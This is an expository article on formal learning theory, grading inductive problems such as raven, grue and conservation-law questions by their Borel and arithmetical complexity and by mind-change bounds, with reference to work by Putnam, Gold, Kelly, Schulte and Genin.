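# Formal learning theory and the grading of inductive problems by Borel and arithmetical complexity

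## How an inductive problem is stated and graded

Formal learning theory is a field between mathematical logic and the philosophy of science. Given an empirical question and a description of the evidence that might come in, it studies whether any method of reading that evidence is sure to arrive at the right answer. It has little to do with psychology. The classical theory also differs from statistical learning theory, in which computer scientists prove that a program trained on random samples will probably be approximately correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), the tradition stemming from Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s is nonstatistical, and only recent research has extended it to random samples.

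The tradition's central finding is that inductive problems come in grades. A finite amount of evidence can answer some questions conclusively. For others, a method can settle on the right answer, but nobody can ever know that it has. For still others, every method fails on some possible course of experience. A problem's grade depends on the logical complexity of the hypothesis, which logicians could already measure with the Borel and arithmetical hierarchies.

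### Streams, hypotheses and methods

Suppose observations come in one at a time, each a 0 or a 1. Schulte and Juhl (1996), in *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology*, imagine physicists who report once a year, writing 1 if they have found a new elementary particle and 0 if they have not. If the reports go on forever, they form an infinite sequence called a *data stream*. At any time, a learner has seen only a finite beginning of it.

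A *hypothesis* is the set of data streams on which a claim is correct. "No 1 ever appears" contains only the stream of all 0s, and "a 1 appears at some point" contains every other stream. A hypothesis therefore keeps only what a claim implies about the observations. Two theories that agree about every observation forever are the same hypothesis, and no method can choose between them. Things that nobody ever observes are also left out. When Schulte and Juhl speak of "all swans are white", they mean all observed swans, and in effect assume that any non-white swan will eventually turn up in the data. That is a substantial assumption about how the evidence reaches the inquirer, and the mathematics does not justify it.

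The inquirer's *background assumptions* are also a set of data streams, the ones that the inquirer treats as possible. A *method*, or learner, is a function that takes a finite sequence of observations and returns a conjecture. An *ideal* learner may be any such function, including one that no computer could calculate, while a *computable* learner must be a program. The notion of an ideal learner is useful for negative results, because if no function succeeds, the obstacle lies in the evidence and more computing power would not help.

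### Senses of success

For a single hypothesis H, the method returns "yes", "no" or a question mark for no opinion. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, define the possible standards as follows.

A method *verifies H with certainty* if it returns question marks and then "yes" on exactly those streams where H is true. It *refutes H with certainty* if it returns question marks and then "no" on exactly those streams where H is false. It *decides H with certainty* if it does both. The first "yes" or "no" is final. H is verifiable, refutable or decidable if some method verifies, refutes or decides it with certainty.

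The limiting standards don't guarantee that anyone will know when a method has settled on the right answer. A method *verifies H in the limit* if its conjectures are "yes" from some stage on, on exactly the data streams where H is true. When H is false, the method may settle on "no" or switch between the two answers forever. It *refutes H in the limit* if it settles on "no" exactly when H is false, and it *decides H in the limit* if it always settles on the truth. There is no bound on how long settling may take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows William James's phrase that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

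Success with a fixed number of *mind changes* is a standard between success with certainty and success in the limit. A mind change replaces one conjecture with another that is incompatible with it. A method allowed one change is as good as a verifier if it starts with "no", since it can never retract a "yes", and as good as a refuter if it starts with "yes". For "exactly one 1 appears", a method that starts with "no" can switch to "yes" at the first 1 and back to "no" at the second. Two changes are the fewest that suffice from that start.

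The weakest standard lets the method return a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. H is *gradually verifiable* if some method's confidence tends to 1 exactly when H is true, possibly without ever reaching it. For example, if H is the hypothesis that the share of 1s in the stream tends to one half, the method can return 1 − |*f* − ½|, where *f* is the share of 1s so far. This value tends to 1 exactly when H is true. The standard adds something only because it doesn't require confidence to tend to 0 when H is false. If a method's confidence tended to 1 whenever H was true and to 0 whenever H was false, rounding it to "yes" above one half and "no" otherwise would decide H in the limit.

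All of these definitions require success on every stream that the background assumptions allow. Kelly and Schulte remark that refuting a hypothesis on one fixed stream is trivial, because a method can output the right truth value forever without looking at the data. To show that no method meets a standard, learning theorists imagine a *demon* who makes the method fail by choosing each digit in response to its conjectures so far. Schulte and Juhl report a limit to this technique. If one assumes the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, there is a hypothesis for which neither a reliable method nor a winning demon exists. Such a hypothesis cannot be one of the Borel sets defined below, because a theorem about infinite games that Donald Martin proved in 1975 guarantees that either the method or the demon can win for those sets.

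Changing the background assumptions can change a problem's grade. For example, if every stream is possible, no method can decide in the limit whether the number of 1s is finite and odd. If the inquirer already knows that the 1s will stop, they can count them and report whether the total so far is odd. The report is correct from the last 1 onward, whenever that comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that background knowledge lowers a problem's complexity and can make an unsolvable problem solvable. A method's reliability therefore depends on assumptions that the method itself does not test.

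A question with more than two answers can be stated as a finite or countably infinite list of mutually exclusive hypotheses that cover every possibility. A method *identifies* the true hypothesis *in the limit* if, after finitely many conjectures, it settles on that hypothesis for good. Schulte and Juhl state that some ideal method succeeds if and only if each hypothesis on the list is decidable in the limit. One can therefore grade the question by grading each answer separately.

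### Open sets and the Borel hierarchy

Comparing hypotheses as sets requires a notion of closeness between streams. Two streams are close if they share a long beginning, which means a learner needs a long time to tell them apart. The set of all infinite streams that extend a given finite beginning, such as 0, 0, 1, is a *basic open set*. An *open* set is any union of basic open sets, and a *closed* set is the complement of an open one.

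A hypothesis is verifiable when each stream in it has some finite beginning that guarantees that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is then the union of the basic open sets given by those beginnings, so it is open. Schulte and Juhl state that a hypothesis is verifiable with certainty if and only if it is open, and refutable with certainty if and only if it is closed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the axioms of topology, the branch of mathematics that studies open sets, in terms of verifiable hypotheses. Any disjunction of verifiable hypotheses is verifiable, even an infinite one, because if it is true, some disjunct is true and evidence for that disjunct will arrive. A conjunction of finitely many verifiable hypotheses is verifiable, because the learner can wait until the evidence for all of them is in. An infinite conjunction may not be verifiable, because the wait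 may never end. For example, "the first digit is 0", "the second digit is 0" and so on are each verifiable, but no finite run of 0s establishes their conjunction, "no 1 ever appears".

Infinite conjunctions can therefore produce sets that are not open, and the *Borel hierarchy* ranks sets by complexity. At its first level, the open sets are Sigma-1 and the closed sets are Pi-1. A set is Sigma-2 if it is a union of countably many closed sets. One example is "only finitely many 1s appear", which means "at most zero 1s, or at most one, or at most two" and so on, where each of these claims is refutable. The Pi-2 sets are the complements of Sigma-2 sets, such as "infinitely many 1s appear". (Topologists write F-sigma for Sigma-2 and G-delta for Pi-2; a footnote in Schulte and Juhl uses the wrong one of these names.) Unions of countably many Pi-2 sets form Sigma-3, and their complements form Pi-3.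 A set that is both Sigma-*n* and Pi-*n* is Delta-*n*. Each level includes all the sets in the levels below it and, on the space of all 0-1 streams, some new ones.

Counting mind changes requires a finer scale within Delta-2. "Exactly one 1 appears" is the open set "at least one 1" minus the open set "at least two 1s". The *difference hierarchy* extends this pattern. A set at its *n*th level comes from *n* open sets, each inside the one before, by taking the first, removing the second, putting back the third and so on. The first level consists of the open sets. No finite level contains every Delta-2 set. For example, no fixed number of mind changes is enough to decide whether the number of 1s is odd, even when the inquirer knows that the 1s will stop, because a demon can add another 1 as often as he likes before stopping.

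### Learners that are programs

The Borel hierarchy does not take computability into account, so a program can fail at a problem that an ideal learner solves. Number all computer programs, and let the *halting stream* have a 1 at place *n* if program *n* eventually stops and a 0 if it runs forever. The hypothesis is that the data stream is exactly this one. An ideal learner refutes it with certainty by comparing each digit with the correct one and returning "no" at the first mismatch. A program cannot do this because it cannot compute the correct digits, as Alan Turing showed in 1936. Kelly and Schulte prove that when the observations come from a finite set and a hypothesis fixes every one of them, a program can verify the hypothesis in the limit only if the hypothesis's predictions are computable. So a program can neither refute the halting-stream hypothesis with certainty nor decide it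 in the limit. The most it can do is refute the hypothesis in the limit, since it can detect a wrong 0 at place *n* once program *n* stops, but a wrong 1 only becomes more suspicious the longer program *n* runs.

The *arithmetical hierarchy* registers the difference. It starts from relations that a program can decide after looking at finitely many digits of the stream, and it counts the alternating quantifiers that one has to put in front of such a relation to define the hypothesis:

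- Sigma-1: for some *x*, *R* holds.
- Pi-1: for every *x*, *R* holds.
- Sigma-2: for some *x* and every *y*, *R* holds.
- Pi-2: for every *x* there is a *y* such that *R* holds.
- Pi-3: for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*, *R* holds.

*R* is the decidable relation, which may depend on the data stream as well as the numbers. Adjacent quantifiers of the same kind count as one. A set is again Delta-*n* if it has both a Sigma-*n* and a Pi-*n* definition. The hypothesis about the share of 1s is Pi-3 because it requires that for every tolerance there is a time such that at every later time the share is within that tolerance of one half.

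This scale suits programs because the standards of success consist of quantifiers. If the learner is a program, then "at stage *m* it returns yes" is a decidable relation. Settling on "yes" means that there is a stage *n* such that the learner returns "yes" at every later stage *m*. That is a Sigma-2 statement, so any hypothesis that a program verifies in the limit is Sigma-2. Gradual success adds a quantifier over degrees of confidence at the front, which leads to Pi-3. These arguments prove one direction of each match between a standard of success and a complexity class. Proving the other direction, that some program succeeds whenever the hypothesis has the right form, requires constructing the program.

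The two hierarchies share their labels because every set at an arithmetical level also belongs to the Borel level with the same name. The converse fails, since there are only countably many programs but uncountably many open sets. *Learning and Computing in the Limit* (Terwijn 2002) connects the two hierarchies through this fact: a function on infinite 0-1 sequences is continuous (each value depends on finitely many digits) exactly when a program can compute it with the help of some fixed infinite list of answers, called an oracle. An ideal learner is in effect a program with whatever oracle it needs. The same table of levels therefore works for both kinds of learner, with Borel levels for ideal learners and arithmetical levels for computable ones.

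| What some method can achieve | Level of the hypothesis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | Sigma-1 (open) | A 1 appears |
| Refutable | Pi-1 (closed) | No 1 appears |
| Decidable with at most *n* mind changes, starting from "no" | *n*th level of the difference hierarchy | For *n* = 2: exactly one 1 appears |
| Decidable in the limit | Delta-2 | The number of 1s is odd, if it is known to be finite |
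| Verifiable in the limit | Sigma-2 | Only finitely many 1s appear |
| Refutable in the limit | Pi-2 | Infinitely many 1s appear |
| Gradually verifiable | Pi-3 | The share of 1s tends to one half |

Decidability with certainty corresponds to Delta-1, the sets that are both open and closed, such as "the first digit is 1". Kelly and Schulte credit Gold and Putnam in 1965 with the correspondences for certainty and for the limit. The correspondence for gradual verification is in Kevin Kelly's book *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996).

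### Trial and error

Putnam and Gold were writing about mathematical questions, in which the whole input is available from the start and only finding the answer takes time. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens to the idea of a decision procedure if the machine may change its answer finitely many times and need not signal when it has finished. He called a property P of numbers a *trial-and-error predicate* if there is a computable function *f*(*x*, *y*) that equals 1 for all large enough *y* when *x* has P, and equals 0 for all large enough *y* when it does not. Halting is a trial-and-error predicate because we can define *f*(*x*, *y*) to be 1 if program *x* has stopped within *y* steps and 0 otherwise, and this value changes at most once as *y* increases.

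Putnam proved that the trial-and-error predicates are exactly those at level Delta-2. One direction follows from counting quantifiers. For the other, suppose that P and its negation both have Sigma-2 definitions. Each definition is then satisfied exactly when some number passes every test in an infinite series. The procedure puts the candidate numbers for both definitions into one list and, at stage *y*, finds the first candidate that has not failed any of its first *y* tests. It answers "yes" if that candidate comes from the definition of P and "no" if it comes from the definition of the negation. Only the true side has a candidate that passes every test. All the candidates ahead of the first such one eventually fail, and from then on the answer is correct and does not change. Methods that learn from data often use the same trick of choosing the first candidate that has not yet failed.

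Putnam also characterized the predicates for which some fixed number *k* of mind changes is enough on every input. They are exactly the predicates that can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from *recursively enumerable* ones, meaning those whose members a program can list. These predicates are the arithmetical counterpart of the finite levels of the difference hierarchy.

Logicians now usually speak of *limit computable* sets. Terwijn traces the result that these are exactly the Delta-2 sets to an earlier lemma by Joseph Shoenfield, which Gold apparently did not know about. A set is also limit computable exactly when a program with access to the halting problem's answers could compute it. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) shows that repeating Gold's limit operation, which means taking limits of limits, characterises every level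 of the arithmetical hierarchy above the first.

A mathematician waiting to see whether a program will stop is thus in much the same position as a naturalist waiting for a black swan. Kelly argues in *Uncomputability* (2004) that the similarity is deep. Many philosophers see science as a process that converges to the truth without any sign that it has done so, and he recommends taking the same attitude to uncomputable problems. Terwijn extends the limit lemma to infinite 0-1 sequences, with a class of sequences representing the background assumptions. For any such class, a program that reads more and more of a sequence from the class can decide a claim about the sequence in the limit if and only if the claim has both a Sigma-2 and a Pi-2 definition within that class.

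### Origins and aim of the programme

Putnam came to induction as a critic of Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to base inductive reasoning on a logic of probability. In 1963 he published a diagonal argument against Carnap's programme. According to Sterkenburg (2017), readers have generally taken it to show that no universal algorithm for induction exists. The trial-and-error paper, which Putnam (1961) first issued as a New York University report, appeared in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, directly after Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965). In Gold's paper, an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if its guesses are all correct and the same after some finite point. Two years later Gold published a paper applying this idea to the learning of languages from example sentences, and much of the later research in computer science builds on that paper.

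Philosophers took the theory up again in the 1980s. In *Convergence to the Truth and Nothing but the Truth* (1989), Kelly and Glymour used it to ask under what circumstances science can fulfil the hope that inquiry eventually answers every clear question. Kelly then developed the subject in a book, *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, using topology and the Borel and arithmetical hierarchies. *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (Genin 2018) traces the approach further back, to Hans Reichenbach, who defended estimating a probability by the frequency observed so far, arguing that this rule converges to the true value if any method does.

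Reichenbach's defence already contains the programme's unifying aim, which philosophers call *reliabilist*. A method is judged by whether it finds the truth in every possibility that the background assumptions leave open. In many accounts of scientific reasoning, the test is instead whether a person's beliefs at a given moment fit together and fit the evidence. Genin complains that these accounts rarely explain how coherent beliefs lead to true ones, and he quotes Carnap's admission that the validity of his inductive logic was "an entirely different question" from its fidelity to customary thinking. Kelly borrows his standard from computer science, where a procedure is justified if one can prove that no other could do better. By this standard, a learner is not at fault for never being certain when no method could achieve certainty.

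Critics have long replied that convergence is too weak a requirement. A method can behave in any way for the first million observations and still settle on the truth afterwards, and Carnap pointed out that infinitely many rules converge to the same frequencies as Reichenbach's while giving different estimates along the way. The objection is correct, and convergence alone does not determine what anyone should believe today. Kelly, Schulte and others answer it by adding a further aim, that the method should reach the truth with as few mind changes as the problem allows. Where a fixed bound on mind changes exists, this aim severely restricts what a method may conjecture early on. In more complex problems, where a demon can force any number of reversals out of every method, counting mind changes no longer separates good methods from bad ones. Genin and Kelly have therefore turned to subtler faults,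 such as dropping an answer and later having to return to it.

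## Are all ravens black? Laws that one observation can refute

An ornithologist examines ravens one at a time and writes 0 for a black raven and 1 for a raven of any other colour. "All observed ravens are black" is the hypothesis that no 1 ever appears. If the ornithologist treats every stream of 0s and 1s as possible, a method can refute the hypothesis with certainty by returning "?" until the first 1 appears and "no" from then on.

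No method can verify it with certainty. To see why, take any method at all and let a demon choose the ravens:

1. The demon shows black ravens until the method returns "yes".
2. If the method never returns "yes", the demon shows black ravens forever. The hypothesis is true on this stream, and the method has failed to verify it.
3. If the method returns "yes" after *n* black ravens, the demon makes raven *n* + 1 white. The hypothesis is false on this stream, and the method cannot take its answer back.

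The demon needs to know only the method's outputs, so the argument applies to ideal learners as well as to programs. Schulte (2001) points out in *Inferring Conservation Laws in Particle Physics* that the demon represents the inquirer's ignorance, not malice in nature. The more the inquirer knows, the fewer moves the demon has. If the ornithologist knew that any non-black raven would turn up among the first thousand, the demon could not make the third move after that point, and a thousand observations would decide the question.

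The demon wins because every finite run of 0s has a continuation that contains a 1, so the hypothesis is not open. In general, a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when it is open. To prove that every verifiable hypothesis is open, suppose that some method verifies H with certainty, and collect all the finite sequences on which it returns "yes". H is true on every stream that extends one of these sequences, because the method never returns "yes" when H is false. Every stream in H extends one of them, because the method eventually returns "yes" whenever H is true. So H is the union of the basic open sets that these sequences define, and it is open.

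For the other direction, suppose that H is open. Let the method return "yes" as soon as H is true on every stream that extends the data so far, and a question mark until then. If H is true, the method eventually returns "yes", because the actual stream lies in a basic open set inside H. If H is false, it never does, because the actual stream always extends the data. Replacing H with its complement and "yes" with "no" proves that the refutable hypotheses are the closed ones. If the background assumptions exclude some streams, the same proof works when restricted to the remaining streams.

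The ornithologist can still answer the question without being certain. A bold method conjectures that all ravens are black until a non-black one appears, and then conjectures the opposite for good. It settles on the truth on every stream of observations and changes its conjecture at most once. A sceptical method that waits for proof never answers if every raven is black. Schulte (2005) explains in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* that we can object to this failure and still accept that the next raven could always be white.

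### Popper's falsifiability

Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be capable of conflicting with possible observations. This condition is weaker than refutability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "the first raven is black and some other raven is not". A white first raven would conflict with this claim, so the claim passes Popper's test. But if all ravens are black, the claim is false and no finite number of observations will show that it is false. The claim is therefore not refutable, though it is verifiable because it is an open set.

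Popper's wording requires only one possible observation that conflicts with the hypothesis, whereas refutability requires that every data stream on which the hypothesis is false have a finite part that conflicts with it. Any refutable hypothesis that could be false is therefore falsifiable in Popper's sense, but so are many hypotheses that aren't refutable. For example, adding "and the first raven is black" to a claim that no finite evidence could refute makes it falsifiable in this sense.

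### Green and grue

Seeing many green emeralds seems to support "all emeralds are green". The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why it doesn't equally support "all emeralds are grue", where an emerald is grue if someone examines it before a certain time *t* and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every green emerald examined before *t* fits both generalizations.

In *The Logic of Reliable and Efficient Inquiry*, Schulte (2001) turns this into an inductive problem. Let grue(*t*) be the hypothesis that the emeralds are green before the *t*th observation and blue from then on. The possible streams are "all green" and grue(*t*) for every *t*, and the task is to identify the right one.

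The natural rule conjectures "all green" until a blue emerald appears at some time *t*, then switches to grue(*t*). It always reaches the right hypothesis with at most one mind change. No reliable method can guarantee fewer, because any such method must conjecture "all green" after seeing enough green emeralds, and the next emerald could still be blue.

Now suppose a reliable method conjectures grue(*t*) after seeing fewer than *t* emeralds, all green. The demon keeps showing green emeralds, including at time *t*. The method must eventually conjecture "all green", since otherwise it would fail on the stream where every emerald is green. By then it has given up grue(*t*), which is one mind change. The demon then shows a blue emerald and forces another. So a reliable method can't guarantee at most one mind change if it projects any grue hypothesis while the emeralds are green. A rule that always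 projects the next grue hypothesis isn't even reliable, because it never conjectures "all green".

Goodman's puzzle was hard partly because the two vocabularies are symmetrical. People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before *t*, green afterwards) would define "green" as "grue before *t* and bleen afterwards", and would find our word strange. The demon argument works in either vocabulary because it depends only on which streams are still possible after which observations. By time *t* the evidence has settled whether grue(*t*) is true, but no amount of evidence ever establishes "all green".

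A method can meet the requirement on mind changes and still wait arbitrarily long before conjecturing anything. Schulte therefore adds a speed requirement, that no other reliable method settles on the truth at least as early on every possible stream and earlier on some. Waiting violates this requirement, and Schulte proves that the natural rule is the only reliable method that satisfies both.

### Simplicity by elimination

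The emerald argument can be generalized by ranking hypotheses. A hypothesis has rank 0 if some finite evidence would be consistent with it alone. After the rank 0 hypotheses are removed, a hypothesis has rank 1 if some finite evidence would be consistent with it and no other remaining hypothesis. The process repeats until no more hypotheses can be removed. Hypotheses with a higher rank count as simpler.

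Observing *t* − 1 green emeralds and then a blue one rules out every hypothesis except grue(*t*), so every grue hypothesis has rank 0. Removing these leaves only "all green", which gets rank 1. For ravens, "some raven is not black" has rank 0 and "all ravens are black" has rank 1. The ranking depends only on which evidence excludes which hypotheses, so it is the same in every language, unlike measures of simplicity based on the length of a description or program.

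Some method identifies the true hypothesis with at most *n* mind changes if and only if every hypothesis has a rank of at most *n*. The demon shows why a hypothesis of rank *n* requires *n* changes. He presents data that fit this hypothesis until the method adopts it. Those data cannot have excluded every other hypothesis of rank *n* − 1 or higher, or the elimination would have removed this one earlier. He therefore switches to data that fit one of those others, waits for the method to follow, and continues down to rank 0. Conversely, a method succeeds if it conjectures a hypothesis only when that hypothesis outranks every other one still possible, since each change then takes the method to a lower rank. In *Mind Change Efficient Learning*, Luo and Schulte prove the theorem for language learning and identify the rank with the "accumulation order" that Georg Cantor introduced for sets of points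 in 1883.

This form of the theorem requires each hypothesis to determine all the evidence, as the emerald hypotheses do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it without that restriction, so it can give the wrong number of mind changes. Suppose we know that at most two ravens are not black, and ask whether the number of non-black ravens is even or odd. Seeing two non-black ravens would leave only "even", so "even" has rank 0 and "odd" has rank 1, which suggests that one mind change is enough. But a demon can show black ravens until the method conjectures "even", then a white one until it conjectures "odd", and then another white one, forcing a second mind change.

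Schulte's more general theorem handles such cases correctly by counting the changes that a demon can force. He can force a method that holds H to change once if H is false on some possible stream. He can force *n* + 1 changes if H is false on some possible stream and, however far he follows that stream, he can still force *n* changes from a method that has adopted the truth about it. A method can achieve a bound of *n* exactly when every possible stream reaches a point after which the demon can't force more than *n* changes from a method that holds the true hypothesis.

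The ranking also gives a version of Ockham's razor, the maxim to prefer simpler theories. According to the *Ockham theorem*, a method that minimizes mind changes adopts a hypothesis only if it is the uniquely simplest one consistent with the data, and abandons it only when the data refute it. While several hypotheses tie for simplest, the method adopts none of them.

A learner must minimize changes of conjecture after every piece of evidence, as well as at the start. Luo and Schulte illustrate this with an unknown set that contains all the whole numbers from some starting number upward. A learner sees the members in any order and has to find the starting number. No finite bound on the number of changes holds in advance. But once a 5 has appeared, a learner who always conjectures the smallest number seen so far will change at most five more times. If the requirement applied only at the start,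 it would not rule out a learner who made dozens of needless changes after seeing the 5.

### Does the long run permit anything in the short run?

Carnap's objection to Reichenbach, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon later repeated, also applies to emeralds. A reliable method could predict blue after each of the first million green emeralds, as long as it settled on "all green" afterwards. In 1945 Carnap asked for a "more general and stronger method" of deciding which of two convergent rules has the better chance of success. Genin replies that Carnap never found a method that didn't depend on a prior choice of probabilities.

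Mind-change optimality doesn't need such a choice, and it rules out the million wrong predictions. A method that minimizes mind changes must conjecture "all green" or make no conjecture as long as every emerald observed is green. How widely this reply applies depends on how one counts mind changes, which data streams one treats as possible and which question one asks.

The argument is about the worst-case number of mind changes. If grue(50) is true, a method that projected grue(50) from the start never changes its conjecture, while the natural rule changes once. Neither method does at least as well as the other on every stream. Schulte considers the stricter demand that no reliable rival do at least as well on every stream and better on some, and finds that a reliable method can meet it only when the evidence is sure to settle the question eventually. In a real problem of induction we have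 to compare worst cases, and someone with reason to expect grue(50) might reasonably care more about the likely number of changes than the maximum.

The set of possible streams matters even more. Suppose that only the critical times 1 to *m* are possible. An inquirer can then wait for *m* observations and get the answer without any mind change, so under the norm the inquirer should say nothing until then. Schulte shows that if speed comes first, exactly two rules need at most one mind change, projecting green and projecting grue(*m*), so Goodman's problem of choosing between them returns.

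A different choice of streams favours grue over green. Let the possibilities be "all green", grue(100), and every stream that follows grue(100) past the hundredth emerald and later turns green again for good. The hundredth observation now settles whether "all green" is true, while grue(100) is the hypothesis that no finite evidence can establish. By the same argument, an optimal method that has seen fifty green emeralds may project grue(100) but not green. In another variant, which Schulte calls Hypergrue, a first colour change at time *t* makes up to *t* further changes possible. The natural rule's approach still leads to the truth, but the number of mind changes has no fixed bound, so minimizing the worst case provides no guidance at the outset.

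Schulte accepts that the asymmetry between green and grue comes from the hypotheses we are willing to entertain. Recent work on related problems has similar limits. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) proves that whenever some method can eventually stop making prediction errors, a method guided by a preference over finite evidence can too. The preference need not be for simplicity, and the guarantee covers only the class of targets that the inquirer has chosen. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the philosopher John Norton's worry that a preference for simple models is really an assumption about the domain, so that any justification of it is circular. Using the elimination ranking doesn't require assuming that the simple hypothesis is true or even probable, but the ranking does depend on what the inquirer considers possible.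 The reply therefore meets Salmon's objection but doesn't fully solve Goodman's riddle, since the ranking can't help someone who is unsure whether to take the green-centred or the grue-centred set of streams seriously.

Whether minimizing mind changes gives us a reason to expect green also depends on the question. If we ask only what colour the next emerald will be, it gives us no reason, because a method that waits for that one observation never has to change its mind. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick similarly objects that efficient convergence to a true theory has nothing to do with the accuracy of the theory's next prediction. Genin answers that we can justify our methods and need no further reason to rely on what they produce, and that prediction and theory choice may call for different methods. Genin concedes that the first answer gives no reason to think our best theories' predictions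 are accurate.

### Never dropping a truth for a falsehood

Replacing a false conjecture with a true one is progress, and Genin and Kelly require methods to avoid only *regressive* mind changes, in which new evidence leads a method to abandon a truth for a falsehood. The bold method never makes such a change, but a contrary ornithologist might. Suppose she sees only black ravens and conjectures that some raven is not black. If black ravens keep coming, she must eventually switch to "all ravens are black" for her method to be reliable. If a white raven then appears, her first conjecture was true and she dropped it for a false one.

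This norm is easier to accept than a ban on all unnecessary mind changes, but it is weaker. In the emerald problem, a method may conjecture grue(1), grue(2) and grue(3) in turn as green emeralds refute them, because it is only replacing one false answer with another. It makes no regressive change as long as, once it adopts "all green", it keeps that answer until a blue emerald appears. If the question is instead whether all emeralds are green, the norm forbids conjecturing "not" while only green ones have appeared, as with the ravens. So the advice again depends on how one divides the possibilities into answers.

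Genin and Kelly's general theorem uses a partial ordering of hypotheses by simplicity. H is simpler than H′ if all evidence consistent with H is also consistent with H′, but not the other way round. Linear laws are simpler than quadratic ones if the quadratic family includes straight lines as a limiting case of its fit to finite data. "All green" is simpler than "not all green", but not simpler than grue(5), since five green emeralds refute grue(5). Genin and Kelly prove that a method can avoid returning to an answer it has dropped only if it never chooses a hypothesis when a simpler one fits the data. A method that breaks this rule risks a regressive change only when the truth is complex, as when a white raven exists. The argument for starting with simple hypotheses therefore doesn't assume that the world is simple.

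### Conservation laws in particle physics

Schulte has applied this analysis to the problem of working out which reactions among subatomic particles are possible. Each datum is an observed reaction. A theory is correct if it allows every reaction that physicists ever observe and forbids all others. As with the ravens, this assumes that whatever can happen will eventually appear in the data. Particle physicists make a similar assumption, that anything not forbidden must happen, which they jokingly call Gell-Mann's totalitarian principle.

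Schulte asks how many particles called pions a collision between two protons can produce. Without further assumptions, this problem has no reliable solution. The demon shows collisions without pions until the theorist concludes that none are possible, then collisions with one pion until the theorist concludes that one is the maximum, then a collision with two, and so on. If the theorist settles on a maximum, the demon exceeds it, so the theory is false. If the theorist settles on "any number", the demon never shows a larger number again, and that theory is false too. Otherwise, the theorist never settles on an answer.

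The demon cannot make these moves if reactions must obey conservation laws. Each law that Schulte studies assigns every type of particle a fixed number, such as its electric charge, and allows a reaction only if the total is the same before and after. Suppose two protons collide and produce two protons and a pion. The protons balance, so the pion must carry zero of every conserved quantity, and no conservation law limits the number of pions. One observation therefore settles a question that the demon could otherwise have kept open forever.

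The general method uses linear algebra. With *n* known types of particle, one can write each reaction as a list of *n* numbers, each giving how many particles of one type go in minus how many come out. If two reactions conserve a quantity, so does any sum or multiple of them. The possible reactions must therefore include every linear combination of the observed ones, apart from those that other physical knowledge excludes. Conversely, Schulte proves that any collection of reactions closed in this way fits some set of conservation laws.

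Schulte's rule chooses laws that allow exactly the linear combinations of the reactions observed so far. A new reaction refutes these laws only if it is not a combination of earlier ones. This can happen at most *n* times in an *n*-dimensional space, so the rule needs at most *n* mind changes. Schulte shows that it is the only reliable rule that achieves the best bound on mind changes while converging as fast as possible. Each additional independent law raises a theory's simplicity rank by one, so the simplest theory rules out the most reactions.

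Undetected particles make the problem harder. Suppose that physicists observe particle K turning into particle μ, and two Ks colliding to give two Ks and two μs. The second reaction forces μ to carry zero of any conserved quantity, and the first then forces K to carry zero too, so no conservation law can forbid any reaction among these particles. But if the second reaction also produced an unseen particle with value −2, K and μ can each carry 1, and the resulting law forbids two Ks from turning into a single μ. Fitting the data as closely as possible can therefore require positing more entities, contrary to the popular reading of Ockham's razor. If the number of hidden particles is finite but unknown, a reliable method exists, but there is no bound on its mind changes. If there may be infinitely many hidden particles, no method is reliable.

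In *How Particle Physics Cut Nature At Its Joints*, Schulte (2008) used a program to apply the rule to 205 observed reactions, 199 of them particle decays from a standard reference work. The resulting laws allowed exactly the same reactions as the conservation laws for electric charge, baryon number, and electron, muon and tau number in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Schulte later extended the program to hidden particles, and it correctly indicated the electron antineutrino.

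These are reconstructions after the fact, from data that physicists had already sorted and interpreted. Infinitely many sets of laws make the same predictions, and physicists also had other information, such as the particles' masses. The agreement shows that physicists reached the conclusions an efficient method would reach, but not that efficiency was their reason. Schulte's comparison covers only the Standard Model as it stood before experiments between 1998 and 2000 showed that neutrinos have mass. That mass allows a muon neutrino to turn into a tau neutrino, which violates the conservation of muon number. Adding this reaction to the data would lead to one more mind change, in which the rule replaces the separate conservation of muon number and tau number with the conservation of their sum.

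## Do the exceptions ever stop? Claims that no finite evidence settles

Schulte and Juhl imagine yearly reports in which a 1 means that physicists have found a new kind of elementary particle. The hypothesis that there are only finitely many kinds is then the hypothesis that only finitely many 1s will appear. Many claims have the same form, for example that an epidemic will one day end for good, or that an AI system will misbehave only finitely often.

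After any finite sequence of reports, the discoveries may stop or may go on forever, so the hypothesis is neither verifiable nor refutable. Neither it nor its negation passes even Popper's weaker test, because no possible observation conflicts with either. Both answers to the physicists' question would be unscientific by that criterion. A method can still use the evidence to reach the truth, in a limited sense.

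### A method that verifies and a demon that stops it from deciding

The hypothesis "only finitely many 1s appear" is Sigma-2 because it is a union of the refutable claims "at most *n* 1s appear". In terms of quantifiers, there is a place *x* such that for every later place *y*, digit *y* is 0. A method can verify this hypothesis in the limit by returning "yes" after every 0 and "no" after every 1. If the 1s stop, it returns "yes" from then on. If they never stop, it returns "no" infinitely often, so it never settles on "yes".

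This may be little help when the hypothesis is false. If a 1 appears at every millionth place forever, the method is wrong 999,999 times in every million. A better method returns "yes" only when the current run of 0s is longer than every earlier run. On the stream with a 1 at every millionth place, it soon settles on "no". It still verifies the hypothesis, because if the 1s stop, the last run of 0s eventually becomes longer than all the rest. But if the 1s go on forever with ever longer gaps between them, it too returns "yes" infinitely often.

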